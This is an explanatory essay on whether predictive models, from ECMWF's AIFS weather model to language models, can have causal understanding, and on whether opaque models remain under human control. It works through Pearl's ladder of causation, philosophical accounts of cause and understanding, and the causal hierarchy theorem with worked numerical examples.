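# Correlation, causal understanding and explainability in predictive models

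## The two claims and the terms they use

A predictive model is a computer system with numbers that its developers adjust to make its outputs match observed data as closely as possible. Spam filters, credit scores, weather forecasts and chatbots use such models. One common claim about them is that they capture only correlations and therefore have no understanding of causes. Another is that they stay under human control, even though nobody can fully explain them, because people choose how to train them and whether to use them, and can repeat the process.

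Both claims come up in discussions of one weather model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, made it operational in February 2025 alongside an older system that computes the weather from the equations of physics. In ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box*, Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning expert at the centre, acknowledges that AI models "rely on correlations and haven't explicitly learned physics". ECMWF's user guide calls the AI process a "black box" whose results users may find hard to explain. Yet Dramsch wants the model to inform "a trusted body that makes the final decisions", and the centre retrains the model whenever it introduces a new version of its forecasting system. Dramsch draws neither conclusion outright, but this material could support both.

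### How developers fit a model

Fitting takes data, parameters, a measure of error and a rule for correction. The data for AIFS come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with runs of a physics-based model; for the version that issues a single forecast, ECMWF used the years 1979 to 2022. Each training example pairs an input (the state of the atmosphere at some moment and six hours earlier) with a target (the state six hours later). The parameters, or weights, set how strongly each part of the input affects each part of the output, and they start out random. The measure of error, or loss, is a single number for how far the model's forecasts lie from the targets. If θ stands for all the parameters and f_θ(x) for the model's output on input x, the loss over n examples is

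L(θ) = (1/n) Σ error(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and each correction moves the parameters a small step η in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Suppose a toy model has one parameter, w, and forecasts the temperature in six hours as w times the temperature now. If it is 10 degrees now and 12 degrees six hours later, and w starts at 1, the forecast is 10 and the squared error is (10 − 12)² = 4. The derivative of that error with respect to w is 2 × (10 − 12) × 10 = −40, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.001, w moves to 1.04, the forecast to 10.4 and the squared error to 2.56. Real training repeats this correction many times, for all the parameters at once.

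To forecast further ahead, AIFS uses its own six-hour forecast as the next input and repeats this for up to 15 days. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes two phases of training. The first uses single six-hour steps. The second, called "rollout fine-tuning", starts from the weights learned in the first and uses chains of these steps. Nobody builds a law of motion or a conservation law into the model at any stage. The ECMWF guide notes that the observations implicitly contain the physics of the atmosphere, but that the fitted model need not imitate it.

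A language model is a predictive model of text. Its input is a passage of text, its target is the word or word fragment that came next in the original document, and its output is a probability for every possible continuation. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes the loss as −log p_θ(y | x), where p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gave to y, the continuation that followed the text x. Suppose a document contains the words "the barometer fell, and that night came a storm". If the model gave "storm" a probability of one half, the loss at that word is 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6, and the correction to the model is larger.

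Chatbot developers usually add a further stage, training by reward. The model produces a whole answer, the answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from another model, which developers have fitted to people's preferences between answers. The chatbot model therefore trains on its own outputs, and the aim is a high score rather than a match with recorded text. A finished chatbot began as a predictive model in the strict sense, a system trained only to predict text, and training by reward then adjusted the same parameters further.

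### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

The needle of a household barometer falls before storms, so the reading and the storm are correlated. Correlation here means any statistical dependence between quantities, including complex nonlinear patterns. The needle does not cause the storm. Low air pressure moves the needle and helps produce the storm. This makes air pressure a confounder, which is a common cause that makes two quantities correlate even if neither affects the other.

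An intervention sets a quantity from outside. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle down with a finger intervenes on the reading, which is written do(reading = low). A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, if the needle stood low yesterday and a storm came, we can ask whether the storm would still have come had someone jammed the needle at "fair".

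The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these kinds of questions in a three-level hierarchy, often called the ladder of causation. The lowest level, association, concerns P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y when X is observed to be x. The second, intervention, concerns P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when X is set to x. The third, the counterfactual level, concerns P(Y_x | X = x′, Y = y′), the probability that Y would have occurred if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′.

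An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose that pressure is low on 20 of every 100 days, that storms come on 16 of those days and on 4 of the other 80, and that the needle follows the pressure perfectly.

| Level | Question about the barometer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The needle reads low. How likely is a storm? | 80% |
| Intervention | Someone pushes the needle to low. How likely is a storm? | 20% |
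| Counterfactual | The needle read low and a storm came. How likely was a storm that day, had someone jammed the needle at "fair"? | 100% |

Pushing the needle does not change the air pressure, so storms still occur at their usual rate of 20 days in 100. The counterfactual answer is higher because it holds fixed what happened on one particular day, when the pressure was low and there was a storm that the needle did not cause. Anyone can calculate the 80% from a logbook of readings and storms. The other two answers also require knowing that needles do not affect the weather, and there are theorems about when such extra knowledge is necessary.

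### Explainability, opacity and secrecy

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out and state why a model produces its outputs. An explanation may cover one output or the whole model; *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses "local explainability" for an account of a single decision that leaves the rest of the model unexplained. Opacity is the lack of an explanation, and it can persist even when every number in the model is visible. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) attributes the opacity of these models to the way they represent the atmosphere between input and output, as a long list of numbers with no obvious counterpart in temperature, wind or anything else a meteorologist measures. According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, experts in computer science also find it hard to work out why an AI application responds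 to an input as it does.

Philosophers have tried to distinguish degrees of opacity. Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person, given their nature, cannot know everything about it that matters for knowledge. Boge and Paul Grünke extended this into a scale. A process is opaque if some of its relevant elements are unknown, essentially opaque if one cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if no one can. Someone who says "nobody can explain this model" might mean any of these, from a gap in present research to a permanent limit.

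A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. A bank may refuse to publish even a simple credit-scoring formula. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished opacity due to intentional secrecy by companies and states, opacity due to the public's lack of technical training, and opacity that arises from the scale and character of machine-learning algorithms themselves. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish only deliberate and technical opacity. They trace technical opacity to the fitting process, which often produces complicated and unintuitive mathematical relations between inputs and outputs.

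An order to disclose a model can end its secrecy without making it less complex. An article in Scientific American describes a "glass box" as a system whose algorithm, training data and model are all public, but adds that researchers sometimes call parts of even these systems a black box. AIFS is more like a glass box than a secret system, because ECMWF describes it as an open model and reworked its code into a framework named Anemoi so that a wider community could build on it. A commercial chatbot may be both secret and hard to understand. ChatGPT's terms of use, as Cofone and Strandburg note, forbid many ways of reverse engineering it, and a user who obtained all its parameters would still have to make sense of them.

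### Argument A: from correlation to a lack of causal understanding

With these terms in place, the claim about causes becomes an argument with three premises.

- A1. Developers train the model only to predict: they adjust its parameters to reduce its error on observed data.
- A2. Those data contain only correlations.
- A3. Correlations do not settle what causes what.
- Conclusion. Therefore the model has no causal understanding.

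Causal understanding is the ability to grasp what depends on what and to apply this in new situations. Accounts differ on what should count as having it.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates A3 with boxers, who typically do not wear glasses. A model can therefore use boxing as a reliable sign of reasonable eyesight, but nobody should expect boxing classes to improve their vision. Predictive methods of this kind assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and a short-sighted person who takes up boxing to see better breaks that assumption. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) argues from A1 that, because fitting only minimises predictive error, being easy to read does not give a model causal understanding, which has to come from an explicit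 causal framework. Higgs (2026) asks, without answering, whether the internal logic of weather models is physically sensible or "merely statistically convenient".

Fokoué gives the most complete recent version of the claim, holding that any system that learns exclusively from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", or association, and that this includes virtually all current language models. On this view, when one of these models appears to reason about causes, the appearance must come from regularities in its training text. Fokoué extends the argument to training by reward, because the model used to score outputs is also fitted to observed preferences and so may have learned to favor length or a confident tone instead of the quality people cared about.

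In Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, Pearl observes that language models learn from texts "written by authors who already have causal models of the world", and can extract information from those texts without any experience of the underlying data. The article concludes that the models' output reflects those authors' causal understanding in a weak sense.

### Argument B: from human choices to human control

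The claim about control can be set out in the same way.

- B1. Nobody can fully explain why the model gives the outputs it gives.
- B2. People nevertheless choose how to train the model, and whether and where to deploy it.
- B3. People can repeat both the training and the deployment.
- Conclusion. Therefore the model is under human control.

B1 is a concession, so it does not support the conclusion, which is meant to hold despite it. Human control, in the broad sense, is people's ability to decide how to make and use a model, to foresee and steer what it does, and to stop or change it. Writers often use the term for only some of these abilities.

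The closest scholarly argument to this one is in Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which replies to Humphreys's worry that machine learning pushes scientists out of the centre of science. Ratti accepts that the internal representations are opaque but points out that they are only one part of the system. People define the problem, gather and clean the data, develop and validate the model, and deploy it. Many of these steps call for judgement. A team that builds a tumour classifier, for example, has to decide how to weigh missed tumours against false alarms, and that decision affects which model it ends up with. *Humans Outside the Loop* (2023) similarly argues that "humans exert agency and control" through data selection, design, training, testing and tuning.

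Ratti's own conclusion, that scientists have "at least partial epistemic control", is more modest than that of argument B. Scientists have epistemic control when a method is held to the standards of their field and they can trace how it works. Ratti treats this control as a matter of degree, and adds that machine learning in turn shifts a field towards goals that opaque models serve well, such as classification, and away from explanation.

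B3 relies on reproducibility, the ability to repeat a computation, a training run or a finding and get the same result. An AIFS forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to the ECMWF guide, so forecasters can repeat one as often as they need.

Other writers start from B1 and reach the opposite conclusion. *Human-controllable AI* argues that control requires transparency and that people need explainability to intervene in a system's decisions. In *Behind the Curtain*, the journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that leading AI developers admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. They quote Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, who says that developers cannot design specific behaviours into these models as they could with ordinary software, and are instead "sort of growing" them.

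## What would count as causal understanding

Whether argument A succeeds depends on what one accepts as causal understanding. People judge whether a model grasps what depends on what by its answers, its reasoning, its inner workings or its actions, which gives four candidate criteria.

- *Statement*: stating correct causal facts, for example that low air pressure helps to produce storms and barometer needles do not.
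- *Inference*: working out causal conclusions from new information. Given a description of an unfamiliar machine in which one sensor drives both a dial and an alarm, a system that meets this criterion concludes that turning the dial by hand will not set off the alarm.
- *Structure*: having internal structure that mirrors causal structure and drives the output. In a weather model, some internal state would stand for air pressure, and altering it would alter the forecast as a real change of pressure alters the weather.
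- *Action*: acting or experimenting successfully when conditions change, for example by still forecasting well after someone has jammed the needle, or by jamming it on purpose to see whether storms still come.

Accurate prediction does not count as causal understanding, because one formula could predict Y from X equally well whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. As Loftus argues in *Position* (2024), a causal model assumes more than a predictive one, and an experiment can refute it in more ways. If someone manipulates X and Y stays the same, that result counts against the claim that X causes Y but not against the predictive formula.

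### What makes a fact causal

All four criteria mention causes, but philosophers do not agree on what causes are. According to *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), nobody has produced a reasonably successful analysis of any philosophical concept of cause. Two accounts matter most for argument A, because they differ on how closely causation is related to correlation.

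In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that someone who sees one billiard ball strike another for the first time sees only that one motion follows the other. After many similar collisions, the person expects the second motion on seeing the first and calls the two connected, although nothing new has appeared in the collisions. Hume therefore defined a cause as something followed by another thing, where things like the first are always followed by things like the second. He then restated this definition as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but that is a counterfactual and makes a different claim.

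Later regularity theorists kept to the first definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), one event causes another if it is next to the other in space and time, comes before it, and events of its type are always followed by events of the other's type. They posit no hidden powers behind the pattern. Since people can observe order and nearness, the search for causes becomes a search for regularities, which is close to fitting a model to data. On this view, premise A3, that correlations do not settle what causes what, is somewhat weaker.

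A regularity theory of causation can still distinguish correlation from cause. If regular succession were enough, the crowing of cocks would cause sunrise, and a barometer needle would cause storms if a storm followed its every fall. John Stuart Mill replied that the regularity has to be a law of nature. David Lewis later described laws as the generalisations that belong to every true system of statements with the best balance of simplicity and informativeness, and such a system would not include a rule about cocks crowing before sunrise. Whether a pattern is causal therefore depends on how it fits with all the others. On this view, a learner that compressed many observations into a few general rules would be using the right method. But the relevant patterns cover the whole history of the world, including every occasion on which someone pushes a barometer needle, and a logbook of undisturbed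 readings omits those occasions.

Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward start from experiments instead. On their interventionist account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Woodward spells out what an intervention has to be like:

- It takes complete control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
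- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who hands out a useless pill may see patients recover because they expect to, and this tells us nothing about the pill.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. A sailor who reads the air pressure from a second instrument and moves the needle to match has acted freely, but the needle still goes with storms, because the pressure guided the sailor's hand.
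- It leaves Y's other causes as they were.

Critics call Woodward's account circular because it explains causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Woodward replies that one can check whether the conditions for an intervention on X are met without already knowing whether X causes Y, which is also why we can learn from experiments. A natural process with the right causal history also counts as an intervention, and scientists call such a case a natural experiment.

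Woodward treats explanation in the same way. For him, explaining a storm means showing how the weather would have differed if the pressure or humidity had been different. A3 still applies in full for an interventionist, as the barometer example shows.

### Understanding as a grasp of dependence

Many philosophers hold that people who understand something in the world grasp how its parts depend on one another, and that causation is one kind of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and predict whether and how changing one part will affect the others. Stephen Grimm compares this kind of knowledge to a mobile map. When the value of one variable changes, someone who has grasped the map can work out the consequences for the rest. Alison Hills speaks of "cognitive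 control". Someone who understands why one thing is true because of another can draw further inferences from the connection, while someone who accepts the "because" on another person's word may have only a dim sense of how the two are connected.

Others think this makes understanding sound more special than it is. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to notice if it changes. Kareem Khalifa equates understanding with knowing a correct explanation, and thinks it requires only the ordinary skills scientists use to test one explanation against another. The two sides disagree about whether understanding requires a distinct ability, but both expect more than repeating a sentence.

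Understanding may also come in degrees. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén argues that a person can understand a phenomenon without an explanation of it, by grasping a model of the network of dependence around it. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better the person understands the phenomenon. In *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, Linnemann and Michels (2026) object that this puts too weak a condition on the dependencies a scientist has to grasp. The idea of degrees does not depend on the details of Dellsén's account. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) illustrates it with the prediction of planetary positions. Tycho Brahe could predict the positions a short time ahead by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler derived them from ellipses with the sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a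 law of force.

If this is right, the conclusion of argument A is that models have no causal understanding at all. A model that partly grasped a few causal relations would refute it, leaving only the weaker claim that models understand causes less well than people do.

### Five hard cases

A student who has memorised a chemistry textbook can state that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid. Bradford Skow uses the litmus example to argue that a person can know why something happened without understanding why. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, similarly holds that understanding requires both a correct explanation and a grasp of the properties it mentions. On his account, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. The student meets the statement criterion but may fail the inference criterion when given an unfamiliar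 acid.

A standard for causal understanding can be too strict. Grimm notes that people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few know the mechanism. Learning the facts from a book doesn't count against the student either, since a trusted teacher's description can be just as useful as direct experience, according to *Causality in the human niche* (2025). The student falls short because they can do nothing with the sentences except recite them. Critics who say language models merely recite causal facts are in effect comparing them to this student.

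Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine from 1981, takes memorising to its limit. It holds a table that pairs every possible input with a sensible output, so it would pass any test that consists of questions and answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the sceptical picture of language models as one that casts them as real-world approximations of Blockhead. The table fails the structure criterion, because nothing in it stands for what the separate entries have in common. Freeborn expresses the difference through lengths of description. If L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(H) the length of a hypothesis about them, and L(D | H) the length of the details that the hypothesis leaves over, then the hypothesis compresses the data only if

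L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, for instance, has a million entries. The rules of long multiplication take a few lines, reproduce every entry, and also work for 1,001. Compression is not sufficient for understanding, as Freeborn adds, because shortcuts compress too. An image classifier that relies on a picture's background has found a short rule, but it fails when the background changes.

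Blockhead could not be built, because its lookup table would be too large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The case still proves that right answers do not guarantee inner structure. But a system of feasible size that keeps answering new questions correctly cannot be looking up every answer, though it may still be relying on shortcuts.

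Astronomy raises a problem for the action criterion, because astronomers can never intervene on a star. If understanding something required acting on it, they would not understand what makes stars shine. Interventionists do not require this. They accept that the moon's gravity causes the tides, even though there may be no physical way to change only the moon's pull, because a body massive enough to move the moon would also pull on the sea. Woodward argues that scientists can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed, and that this is enough. To understand stars, then, astronomers must be able to say correctly what an intervention would do, even if they cannot carry it out.

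Ma and Narayanan (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that an agent learns about causes by acting and getting feedback, and that a program that only manipulates symbols could not generalise beyond its training. Part of their evidence is that language models perform better when they can use tools, which shows that interaction helps but not that it is necessary. Astronomers draw causal conclusions about objects they cannot manipulate, but they do not refute the argument, because they have pushed and dropped things on Earth since infancy. Their case does show that experience of intervening in one place can support causal conclusions about another.

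A violin maker may know by touch how much wood to shave from a plate but be unable to explain it. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons. People who sort chicks by sex may know the answer without being able to say how, but it would be odd to say that someone understood the American Civil War if they could explain nothing about it. Grimm allows that people can understand things they cannot put into words, and Freeborn grants some understanding of how balls move to an athlete who reliably catches them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the possibility that people grasp causal structure directly by handling things, and only afterwards form a mental map of it. If so, being able to state causal relations is not necessary for understanding them. Whether the skill adapts is a better test. A maker who can adjust to an unfamiliar wood grasps more of what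 depends on what than one who repeats the same strokes on the same wood.

AlphaFold 2, a deep learning model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a harder case. Beisbart reports that it has predicted more than 200 million shapes, a high fraction of them very accurately, and suggests that one could perhaps say it understands protein folding. It might well meet Freeborn's general conditions for understanding: an internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, a stable link between that internal model and the world, and predictions derived from the internal model. Freeborn leaves causes out of this account, but suggests that causal understanding would also require the system to represent, at least implicitly, P(p | do(X = x)) and not merely P(p | X = x), where p is the property.

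For a protein, one such intervention is to replace a single amino acid and check whether the predicted shape changes as the real one does. A model could pass this test, and so capture how shape depends on sequence, without representing anything about how forces fold the chain. Accurate predictions for unaltered proteins don't show whether a model captures either relationship.

### Consciousness and the body

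Some people would deny that a machine understands anything, whatever it did. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book that pairs Chinese inputs with Chinese outputs. Searle argues that this person does not understand Chinese, however good the answers are. A common reply is that the person and the room together understand it.

Peter Menzies and Huw Price hold that we get our concept of causing from "direct personal experience of doing one thing and thence achieving another". On this view, something that had never done anything would lack the source of the concept. Hume had considered a similar idea, that we learn what power is from the effort we feel in overcoming resistance. He objected that this feeling "has no known connexion with any event", so only experience teaches us what follows it. Interventionists can add that a sense of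 acting freely does not separate causes from correlates, as the example of the sailor with two instruments shows.

The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide. Frank Keil's psychological research suggests that people often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. Ma and Narayanan treat consciousness as a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general. They require grounding rather than a body. By grounding they mean consistent links between symbols and something outside them, which they think a digital environment could supply.

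None of this proves that understanding is possible without consciousness, but researchers can test whether a system answers, infers and acts correctly about causes without settling that question. Someone who insists on consciousness may accept all their results and still decline to call it "understanding". Argument A adds nothing to that objection, which would apply equally to an unconscious machine trained on flawless experiments. Premises A1 to A3 are about training and data, and they cast doubt on causal competence, which the four criteria can assess.

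### Which evidence bears on which criterion

| Criterion | Evidence that bears on it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Answers about well-known causes and effects | The training text may contain the answers |
| Inference | Answers about invented or altered situations, with the necessary facts supplied | Familiar wording may give the answer away |
| Structure | Internal states that match causal structure, and the effect on the output of altering them | The states may match without affecting the output |
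| Action | Performance after conditions change; choice and use of experiments | The change may leave a shortcut intact |

The structure criterion needs evidence both that an internal structure matches what it represents and that it guides the output. Beckmann and Queloz retell a story by the researcher Kenneth Li about a crow that overhears people calling out their moves in a board game and begins to call legal moves itself. Someone then finds seeds on its perch, laid out like the pieces on the board. This could be a coincidence. But if the person rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new layout, the seeds must be guiding the calls. The arrangement would also have to capture how each move changes the board to show that the crow grasps causes as well as the current position.

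Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that a forecast of what follows an action is a claim about an intervention only under certain conditions, for example if the actions in the data were random or if no unmeasured factor influenced both action and outcome. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients. A model could then correctly predict that treated patients often die but be wrong about the drug's effect.

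A theorem may establish that no learner could recover a particular causal fact from a given kind of data, or that anything that acts well enough under changing conditions must contain certain information about causes. It applies to a model only to the extent that the model and its data satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

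## What observed data can and cannot settle about causes

Two yes-or-no variables are enough to test premise A3, that correlations do not settle what causes what. Suppose that 40% of households in a town own a dog and go for a walk every day, 40% do neither, 10% own a dog but do not walk, and 10% walk without owning a dog, so the two variables match in 80% of households. Let X = 1 mean that a household owns a dog, and Y = 1 that it walks. At least three causal models would produce exactly these figures.

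- *X causes Y.* Half the households happen to get a dog. Dogs need walks, so a household's walking matches its dog ownership with probability 0.8.
- *Y causes X.* Half the households happen to like walking. Walkers tend to get dogs, so dog ownership matches walking with probability 0.8.
- *A hidden U causes both.* Half the households live near a park (U = 1). All of these own dogs and none of the others do, so X = U, and walking matches U with probability 0.8. The dogs themselves make no difference to walking.

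Suppose the council gives a dog to every household that lacks one, which is the intervention do(X = 1). If X causes Y, 80% of households will walk. In the other two models, owning a dog does not affect walking, so the figure stays at 50%.

| Model | Share that walk, among households with a dog | Share that walk, if the council gives everyone a dog | Share with a dog, if the council makes everyone walk |
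|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden U causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Records of a million more households would not show which of the three models is right, because all three predict the same records. Knowing whether the dogs or the walking came first could rule out one model. If the dogs always came first, walking could not have caused the dog ownership, but the park could still explain both.

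The records do narrow the answer. Half the households already have a dog, so the council's gift changes nothing for them, and 80% of them walk, which is 40% of the town. The records do not show how the other half would respond to a dog. Anywhere from none to all of them might walk, so the share of the town that walks after the gift must be between 40% and 90%. A3 is therefore true in the sense that correlations do not determine the answer, but they can rule some answers out.

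Measuring more quantities does not necessarily reveal the direction of causation either. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y, and a reversed chain in which Y affects Z and Z affects X. If each link copies its input correctly 90% of the time, both chains produce the same data on all three quantities. Yet setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the reversed one.

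### A drug that looks helpful and does harm

An intervention can have the opposite of the effect a correlation suggests. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would.

The explanation is that doctors mostly give the drug to the patients it helps. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. All of them would survive with the drug, and 70% would survive without it. The other patients would all die with the drug, but 30% would survive without it. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. A predictive model could forecast survival well from the hospital's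 records, but an official who acted on its forecasts as if they showed the drug's effects would cause many deaths.

### What experiments leave open

A randomised trial would reveal the harm, because it replaces the doctors' choices with a coin toss. But trials do not settle every causal question. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether a patient gets some treatment (X = 1) and that Y = 1 means the patient survives. Each patient also has a hidden trait U, which is 1 in half of all patients and unrelated to the toss. Compare two models:

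- Y = U. The treatment makes no difference to anyone.
- Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. Patients with U = 0 survive only with the treatment, and patients with U = 1 survive only without it.

In both models, half the treated patients survive and so do half the untreated, so no trial of the treatment, however large, could distinguish the models. But they differ on whether a patient who was treated and died would have lived without the treatment. In the first model, Y = U, so the death means that U was 0 and the patient would have died anyway. In the second, Y = X xor U, so X = 1 and Y = 0 mean that U was 1 and the patient would have lived. The counterfactual probability of survival is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. A court deciding whether the treatment killed this patient would need more information than the trial could provide.

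### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are typical. Their theorem concerns structural causal models, which contain observed quantities, hidden background factors with their probabilities, and a rule that computes each observed quantity from background factors and other observed quantities. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value. A fully specified model determines the answer to every question on all three levels of Pearl's ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

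A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. For example, if intervention collapsed to association, correlations alone would determine the effect of every intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, no level collapses to a lower one, so answering questions at one level generally requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. The proof assumes finitely many observed quantities, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. The result holds for any amount of data or computing power, so training a larger model on more data of the same kind does not remove the limitation.

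"Almost every" here means that if a model is picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the possible models, the probability of picking one in which a level collapses is zero. Such models do exist. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always equals X, experiments settle every counterfactual too. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar result with a different notion of rarity in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They showed that substantial causal conclusions without assumptions are possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense.

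Nature may not pick its mechanisms at random, and machines with exact rules, such as digital circuits, may be among the exceptions. The exceptions all concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals, so this objection is fair there but does not help against A3. Bareinboim and colleagues show that intervention never collapses to association. If the observed quantities depend on one another, one can always build a rival model in which a single hidden factor, like the park in the example of dogs and walking, produces all the correlations and none of the quantities affects another.

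Even if there are no correlations, a rival model can contain an effect that doesn't show up in the data. In one example, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated, but giving everyone the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the quarter of patients it would cure never choose to take it.

The theorem is weaker than Fokoué's claim that systems trained on observational data cannot go beyond association. It shows that the data leave some question about interventions open, but they may still answer other such questions or narrow the possible answers. The theorem also concerns only what the data determine, so a learner could still happen to select the right model and answer questions about interventions correctly, even though its data did not justify choosing that model over the alternatives.

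### Four ways past the theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem does not prove causal inference impossible in general. Much of the field studies what can be inferred with the help of assumptions, and the review *Causal Inference* (2025) treats the need for such assumptions as part of what separates causal analysis from the analysis of associations. Bareinboim (2025) describes the task as a calculation that takes a causal question, assumptions and data, and determines whether the question can be answered from those assumptions and data.

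*Knowledge of the mechanism.* In the drug example, suppose the official knows that doctors chose patients by blood pressure alone, apart from chance. Patients with the same blood pressure are then comparable whether or not they took the drug. The official can work out survival within each group and weight it by the group's size:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here Z is 1 for patients with high blood pressure, who make up 23.75% of the total. All the patients with high blood pressure who took the drug survived, as did 1.64% of the other patients who took it. The sum is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, which is exactly the survival rate if everyone took the drug. Every number in it comes from the hospital's records. The only other input is the assumption about the doctors, which the records cannot confirm, because another model, constructed by Bareinboim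 and colleagues, produces the same records even though the drug has no effect on anyone in it.

Observed data can rule out some causes if the learner makes general assumptions about how causes show up in data. For example, rain and a garden sprinkler both wet a lawn. If the sprinkler runs on a timer, rain and sprinkling are uncorrelated, but each correlates with a wet lawn. If the wet lawn caused both of them, they would normally correlate with each other. So a learner can conclude that wet lawns cause neither rain nor sprinkling, provided it assumes that effects do not cancel out exactly and hide a correlation. This assumption, called faithfulness, fails in the example of the treatment whose benefit does not show in the records.

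Other assumptions can reveal the direction of cause from data on only two quantities. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) mentions a method that assumes straight-line effects and random disturbances that do not follow a bell curve. If there is also no hidden common cause, the prediction errors are statistically independent of the input only when one predicts the effect from the cause. One could therefore infer from measurements alone that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

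Data from several environments can help show whether owning a dog causes people to walk. Suppose a shelter in a neighbouring town has been giving dogs away, and 90% of households there now own one. If dogs cause walking, 74% of households in that town should walk (80% of those with a dog and 20% of the rest). If they do not, the figure should still be 50%. Observing the second town would show which is right, as long as the towns differ in nothing else that affects walking.

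This works because causal mechanisms tend to stay the same when something elsewhere changes. Pearl says in *Turing Award Winner*, an interview on The Peterman Pod, that this stability persuaded him that probability alone could not capture human reasoning. If a carmaker moves one component in a new model, a mechanic's diagnostic knowledge needs only a local correction, provided it runs from causes to effects. There are also theorems about what an agent must have learned about causes if it copes with many such changes.

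An experiment in which the council hands out dogs by lottery would break any link between owning a dog and either parks or a taste for walking. Any remaining correlation, beyond what chance would produce, must be due to the dogs.

### Passive learning from other people's experiments

The theorem supports A3 for data that contain only correlations, so argument A also needs A2, the premise that the training data contain only correlations. A2 is nearly true for the weather model AIFS, because nobody intervened to change the air pressure while instruments recorded the weather. The record does include natural experiments, such as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

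Unlike purely observational data, a language model's training text includes reports of interventions and statements about causes. Medical journals report trials, programmers on internet forums describe how they changed a line of code and what happened next, and textbooks state that barometers do not cause storms. The model learns passively, because it chooses none of the experiments, but passive data are not necessarily observational. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it does not make its results observational.

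If the town's newspaper reports that the council gave every household a dog and that 80% now walk, a reader learns the effect of the intervention without carrying it out. Fokoué counts such a report as one more observation, but the observed text contains information from the second level of the ladder.

### How Pearl's position changed

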